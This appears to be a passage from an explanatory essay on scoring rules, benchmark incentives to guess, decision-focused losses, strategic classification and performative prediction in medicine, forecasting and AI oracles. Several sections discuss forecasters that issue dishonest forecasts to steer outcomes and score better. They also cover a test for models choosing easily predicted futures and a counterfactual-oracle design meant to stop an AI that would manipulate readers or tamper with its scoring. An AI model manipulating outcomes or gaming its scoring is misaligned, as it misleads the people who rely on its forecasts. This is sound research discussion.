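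Choosing the penalty is difficult too, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for a lift's capacity. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the penalty in the question, but they acknowledge that people rarely state one when they use a chatbot. A model could learn to decline to answer when the penalty is stated and still guess in ordinary conversation.

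### What evaluators adopted in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already used a similar measure, the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and has no penalty for declining to answer, according to the company's *All evaluations*. When the index began in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. When GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining, so it scored about −10.

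Artificial Analysis (2026) gives penalties for guessing a small weight in its main ranking. In the version introduced in October, accuracy on the Omniscience questions counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model knows 40 of every 100 answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer the other 60, it gets 4 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guesses, it gets 5.8 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations. Even a weight of 5% can therefore make guessing lower the total score. However, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam counts for another 10% of the ranking and still uses plain accuracy, so guessing helps there.

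In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its separate ranking of models built for making decisions. Right answers now score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. Two different formulas fit this description. One is the average over thresholds given earlier, multiplied by 100. The other starts at 50 and adds half the confidence percentage for a right answer or subtracts it for a wrong one. The second formula rewards claiming 100% confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, so the score's effect on honesty depends on the exact formula used.

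*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four other widely used benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, that still give no credit for declining to answer. The incentive to guess matters most when developers also use a benchmark as a training signal.

### When the better forecast leads to the worse decision

A strictly proper score guarantees that the true probabilities score best, but the better-scoring of two imperfect models won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

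Suppose the tutoring service has to choose between two explanations, A and B. Pupils who read A have a 60% chance of solving a new problem, and those who read B have a 55% chance.

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average squared error | Choice | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 57% | 58% | 0.0009 | B | 55% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | 0.0313 | A | 60% |

Model 2 ranks the better explanation first, even though its average squared error is about 35 times Model 1's. Model 1's errors are small, but they reverse the ranking.

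Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, propose training a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Let c be the true costs of the options and ĉ the predicted costs. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) writes their loss as

loss = cᵀw\*(ĉ) − z\*(c)

Here w\*(ĉ) is the decision that would have the lowest cost if the predictions were true, cᵀw\*(ĉ) is that decision's actual cost, and z\*(c) is the lowest cost possible. The loss is therefore the *regret*, the extra cost of acting on the prediction. If the cost of an explanation is its chance of failure, Model 1 has a regret of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and Model 2 has none.

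Regret is hard to minimise directly. A small change in the forecasts usually leaves the decision as it was, so the regret stays the same and gives the training program no direction in which to move. When the order flips, the regret jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a smoother upper bound that they call SPO+. With two options, where g is the true lead of the better option and h its predicted lead, SPO+ comes to

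max(0, g − 2h)

Model 1 predicts a lead of −0.01 for A, so its SPO+ loss is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The loss falls steadily as the predicted lead h grows and reaches zero when h is half of g, where the predicted order is correct with some margin.

In experiments on finding shortest routes and choosing investments, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that their method could improve decisions considerably, especially when the model was too simple for the data. A model that can represent the true costs, and has enough data, will lead to the best decisions under either loss. But a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and training on decisions puts the errors where they affect the decisions less.

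### Predicting a robot's movements and controlling it

In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a program learns to predict how a machine will respond to each command and uses the predictions to plan its actions. Engineers usually train the predictor to give a high likelihood to the machine's next state, which amounts to using the logarithmic score. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether a higher likelihood led to better control in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run.

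Among 1,000 predictors for the cart and 2,400 for the runner, those with a higher likelihood on data from expert performances tended to earn a higher reward. On data covering the whole range of possible states, likelihood had no clear relationship with reward. On the cart, reward and likelihood on held-out data also peaked at very different points in training, so an engineer who used that likelihood to decide when to stop would miss the best controller.

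Lambert and colleagues then took one good predictor for the cart and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The commands planned with the altered predictor were much the same except at one moment. This proves that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a bad case, because the search was designed to find one.

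*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, calls the relationship between prediction and control highly nuanced. Small errors can compound when a program plans many steps ahead. If each step overstates the cart's speed by 1%, the error after 50 steps is 64%. Yet Bayesian theory supports learning from single steps, because they contain all the information needed to learn the dynamics and to plan. The theory doesn't contradict the experiments, because it describes an ideal learner and they used neural networks with limited data.

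### When the decision changes

The usual defence of ordinary scores is that people use the same forecast for more than one purpose. SPO+ is zero for Model 2, as it would be for a model that stated the true 60% and 55%, so training on SPO+ would not correct Model 2's exaggeration. Suppose the service then adds an explanation C with a known success rate of 65%. With Model 2, the service would still choose A, because the model predicts 80% for it, and pupils would succeed 60% of the time instead of 65%. With Model 1, it would choose C. The exaggeration would also matter if the service offered a human tutor to any pupil whose chance of success was below 70%. Readers of A should get a tutor, but with Model 2 they would not.

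Lambert and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in their own remedy, which gives more weight to training cases near an expert's path. The weighting helped the program learn to balance the pole from less data. But when they trained only on cases very close to that path, performance fell, because the controller strayed into states the predictor hadn't learned. The remedy also requires knowing a good path in advance.

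*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a predictor fitted closely to one task's data is often tolerable while the task stays the same, but that the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. This supports the defence in principle, though the paper doesn't directly test losses like SPO+.

A delivery company that solves the same routing problem every morning therefore risks little by training on regret. The tutoring service uses one forecast to rank explanations, assign tutors and report to parents, so it has more reason to want accurate probabilities.

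## What if a prediction changes what it predicts?

The tutoring service tells parents each pupil's chance of solving a new problem, and it gives a human tutor to pupils whose chance is below 70%. A pupil who hears a low forecast may give up, and a pupil with a tutor may learn enough to solve the problem after all. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only when the forecasts don't affect the outcome.

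A prediction can change the outcome if people respond to being scored or if somebody acts on the prediction. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives an example of each. Drivers who follow an app's route predictions can cause traffic jams that make those predictions wrong. An employment office that predicts long unemployment for someone is more likely to offer them training, which may get them back to work sooner.

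### Looking better and getting better

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the first route as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. The aim of *strategic classification* is to find a rule that stays accurate after people have responded to it.

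Their opening example is the number of books in a pupil's home, which predicts success at school. Suppose a school wants pupils whose homes have at least 50 books, and every family would buy up to 20 books to get a place. If the school publishes a threshold of 50, families with 30 books will buy 20 more and leave them unread. If it publishes a threshold of 70, only families that started with at least 50 will meet it. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with 50 to 69 books have to buy books they don't need. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same burden on people who were already qualified.

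Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a simple form, such as the price difference between two book collections. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They also tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, after modelling what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost model was only roughly right.

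The game assumes that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. It also measures accuracy against people's original features, so it treats every change as gaming, even when the change is a real improvement. A borrower who pays off a debt becomes less likely to default, while one who moves the debt to an account the lender can't see only looks safer. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether changing the feature also changes the outcome.

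Suppose an hour spent adding diagrams lets one of the service's freelance writers raise an explanation's predicted rating by 0.3 stars, but teaches pupils nothing. Spending that hour trying the explanation on a pupil and rewriting it would raise the prediction by only 0.2 stars, but would help pupils learn. Writers paid by predicted rating will add diagrams. If the service cuts the predictor's weight on diagrams by two thirds, an hour of diagrams adds only 0.1 stars, and the writers will test and rewrite instead. The new predictor may fit the old ratings worse, because good explanations often had diagrams, but the service gets better explanations.

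### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers both routes with one definition. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this approach assumes the data change smoothly, whereas strategic classification requires a model of what people want.

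There are now two ways for a model to be the best:

- A *stable* model has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.
- An *optimal* model has the lowest expected loss when we judge every model on the data that this model would produce.

Suppose a website publishes a forecast θ of the chance that a fundraising campaign will reach its target. Donors prefer to back likely winners, so the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the website first announces a 0% chance, 30% of such campaigns succeed. It retrains on those results and announces 30%, and the success rate rises to 45%. Further rounds give 52.5% and 56.25%, halving the distance to 60% each time. A forecast of 60% is accurate, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so it is stable under retraining.

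Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. It must also be smooth, so that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data. Finally, the data must not react too strongly:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of cases can move for each unit of change in the model. For a yes-or-no event, this movement is the change in probability. Squared error has γ = β = 2, so ε must be below 1. In the fundraising example, ε is 0.5. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is why the distance halved.

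Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a jam there, so that a forecast probability of θ makes the chance of a jam 1 − θ, and ε = 1. If the app first announces 20%, jams occur 80% of the time. It retrains and announces 80%, and jams fall to 20%. The forecasts alternate forever, although a forecast of 50% would be stable.

A ridge penalty can stop this, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest one for losses that are not strongly convex. If the app adds θ² to its loss, each new forecast is half the observed frequency. Starting from 20%, the forecasts go to 40%, 30% and 35%, and settle at 33%. But the penalty stabilises the forecast at a wrong value, since the chance of a jam is 67% when the app forecasts 33%.

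The theory also assumes that the same model always has the same effect. This fails if people stop trusting forecasts that were wrong last year. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, describes extensions that account for this. It also covers generative models trained partly on their own output, for which retraining stabilises if the share of generated data is small enough. With more generated text, a language model can lose much of the variety in its original data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses this problem, usually called "model collapse".

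### A better score for a false forecast

The stable forecast of 60% doesn't get the best score. For a forecast of θ, the expected Brier loss is

(0.3 + 0.5θ − θ)² + (0.3 + 0.5θ)(0.7 − 0.5θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ

The first term on the left is the squared error of the forecast, and the second is the unpredictability of the event.

| Announced chance | True chance | Squared error of the forecast | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
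|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Announcing 100% makes the forecast 20 percentage points too high, which adds 0.04 to the loss. But it also makes success more certain, which reduces the loss by 0.08. An inaccurate forecast has the lowest loss because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

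Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one when the loss is strongly convex and the influence is weak. In this example the bound is 50 points, and the actual distance is 40.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that switching to another strictly proper score doesn't solve the problem. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. For every strictly proper score, they construct a case where a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one. They also show that if the influence of forecasts varies in a sufficiently random way, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best score.

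The Brier score does limit the error. For a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most ε times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the fundraising example, a forecast of 100% could therefore be off by up to 25 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average error was equivalent to overstating one outcome's chance by 7 points and understating another's by 7.

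For yes-or-no events, other scores can make the error as small as we like. One kind penalises small misstatements at a rate that grows as e^(Kθ), reducing the error to ε/K. With K = 50, the best forecast in the fundraising example is 62%, and the true chance is then 61%. But this score penalises a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained on it would hardly learn to forecast events with chances near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a small error has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

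These results assume a forecaster that knows how its forecasts influence events and chooses the one with the best expected score. Ordinary retraining instead compares forecasts on data that already exist, so a forecast gets no credit for influencing events, and the website ended up at 60%. A program that published different forecasts and kept whichever scored best afterwards would end up at 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, including repeated retraining under suitable conditions and prediction markets in which every trader is small.

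An honest forecast can do harm. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts are honest, in that they match the chance of a run once readers have seen them: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps retraining its model, it ends at 10% if it started just below 60%, and at 90% if it started just above. The Brier score is equally good at 10% and 90%, so it can't be used to choose the one that makes a run less likely.

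Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines such effects across a whole society. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises its plot, in which a system built to maximise accuracy interferes with the world in ways nobody intended. Stocks rise because the system forecasts that they will, and it nudges people towards more predictable lives. The story shows how a system could become more accurate without making people better off, but it isn't evidence that training would produce such a system. It is least convincing where it moves from a system that predicts accurately to one that chooses forecasts for their effects, because that step depends on how developers train the system.

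*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this tendency. Researchers tell a model they will do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but tell the model they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments in the first case, it may be choosing futures that are easy to forecast.

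### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

If influence is the problem, developers can score a system only on forecasts that had none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. With a small probability, the program hides an answer from everybody, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle with a proper score. Otherwise, it shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The total reward is therefore

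reward = I · S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle gains nothing from influencing its readers, so its best answer is what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would manipulate people if this paid. The design protects against that only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

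One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted figure. The error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. If a company would have made 6 with no forecast, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

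The design's answers are therefore accurate, but they may not tell people what they want to know. An investor wants to know what the company will make after the forecast appears. A warning, however, should describe what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because we act on them.

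The design also collects data slowly. If the program hides one answer in a hundred, getting 500 scores takes 50,000 questions. Somebody must also be able to check the hidden answers, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they can't see the answer. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so people could read every real answer. This variant wastes no answers, but it relies on the planning model being right about a world without forecasts.

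### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm patients while appearing to become more accurate.

In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients predicted to live longer, whose tumours grow slowly. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

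The table adds invented numbers and a contrasting case, in which doctors start giving a heart drug to high-risk patients. Each case has two groups of equal size. Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half.

| | Radiotherapy | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before the model | everyone | nobody |
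| Treated after the model | slow-growing tumours only | high-risk patients only |
| Outcome in the group whose treatment changed | survival falls from 40% to 20% | heart attacks fall from 30% to 15% |
| Outcome in the other group | 60% survive | 10% have heart attacks |
| Outcome for all patients | survival falls from 50% to 40% | heart attacks fall from 20% to 12.5% |
| Ranking accuracy | rises from 60% to 71% | falls from 66% to 56% |

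A hospital that monitored only ranking accuracy would keep the harmful policy and might withdraw the beneficial one. Checking calibration would help a little, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and now 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated only if its use changes nobody's outcome. Poor calibration therefore shows that something changed, but not whether patients are better off.

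Retraining would remove even this signal. The new model would correctly predict 20% for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would go on withholding treatment. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the model would be stable. The hospital also couldn't use its new records to correct the model, because they would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours.

The proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, and the same mix of patients before and after. In simulations with plausible treatment effects, the ranking accuracy of some harmful models rose by more than ten points. The simulations don't show how often hospitals use such models.

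*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, more of them may die, and nobody will notice if better machines could now save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can keep doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If they stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm the prediction, but nobody finds out whether treatment would have failed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

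Predictions don't always have much influence. Liu and colleagues report on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Judges saw the score only in a randomly chosen set of cases. On average, seeing it made a negligible difference to their decisions and to what defendants did afterwards. That average could result from effects that cancel out, such as more leniency towards some defendants and less towards others. The result still shows that developers should measure a predictor's influence rather than assume it.

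### What task definition can do

Withholding the forecast in randomly chosen cases is one way to measure that influence. The tutoring service could hide its forecasts for 1,000 pupils from parents and teachers, then compare those pupils' results with everyone else's. The success rate among the 1,000 would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Their results would also serve as labels that no forecast had influenced, much like the hidden answers in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. However, some of these pupils would miss out on a tutor they needed.

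Hiding forecasts for some of a doctor's patients can distort the comparison, because the doctor may treat those patients differently after learning from the model's forecasts for others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from an earlier experiment with judges to simulate other trial designs. Judges' responses depended on how the experiment assigned cases, how often the model recommended action and how often it was right. A trial of one version of a model may therefore not predict how the next version will influence decisions.

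*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions during data collection, before deployment, to test whether predictions influence outcomes. For example, the fundraising website could show a forecast of 20% for some campaigns and 80% for others, chosen at random. With the influence assumed earlier, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second would succeed. If the forecasts had no influence, the two rates would differ only by chance. But showing people arbitrary forecasts deceives them, so this test is hard to justify where the stakes are high.

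Another option is to limit who sees the forecast. If pupils never see their predicted chance of success, it can't discourage them directly, and teachers can still use it to assign tutors. Secrecy is less reliable against gaming. Hardt and colleagues warn that a hidden rule may leak, that outsiders may infer it from its decisions, and that the law sometimes requires openness. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who estimate a hidden rule from the data they have. Secrecy also doesn't block the second route, because a hospital's model changes treatment whether or not patients know about it.

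The service can deal with that route by including the action in the target. The model then predicts two chances of success for each pupil, such as 55% without a tutor and 75% with one, so assigning a tutor no longer makes the forecast false. For such forecasts, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines scores that depend on the forecast, the action taken and the outcome.

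If people choose actions by comparing conditional forecasts, the forecaster has a new incentive to lie. Suppose a pupil would succeed 60% of the time with method A and 10% of the time with method B, and the service always picks the method with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the service picks A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster instead states 5% for A and 10% for B, the service picks B, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. No pupil then uses method A, so no outcome reveals that its forecast was false.

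The service can remove this incentive by choosing at random some of the time and dividing each loss by the probability of choosing the method it used, as with the untreated patients in the pneumonia example. The expected total is then the loss for A plus the loss for B, whichever method the service favours, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the choice. The honest forecasts have a total loss of 0.33, and the false ones have 0.63. But some pupils will then get method B, which the service has good reason to think is worse.

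Randomising is easier to defend when neither option is clearly better. The service could assign tutors by lot to pupils whose forecast without one is between 65% and 75%, since the 70% cut-off is arbitrary. It would learn how tutoring affects those pupils, but not how it affects pupils with a forecast of 20%, because it would always give them a tutor.
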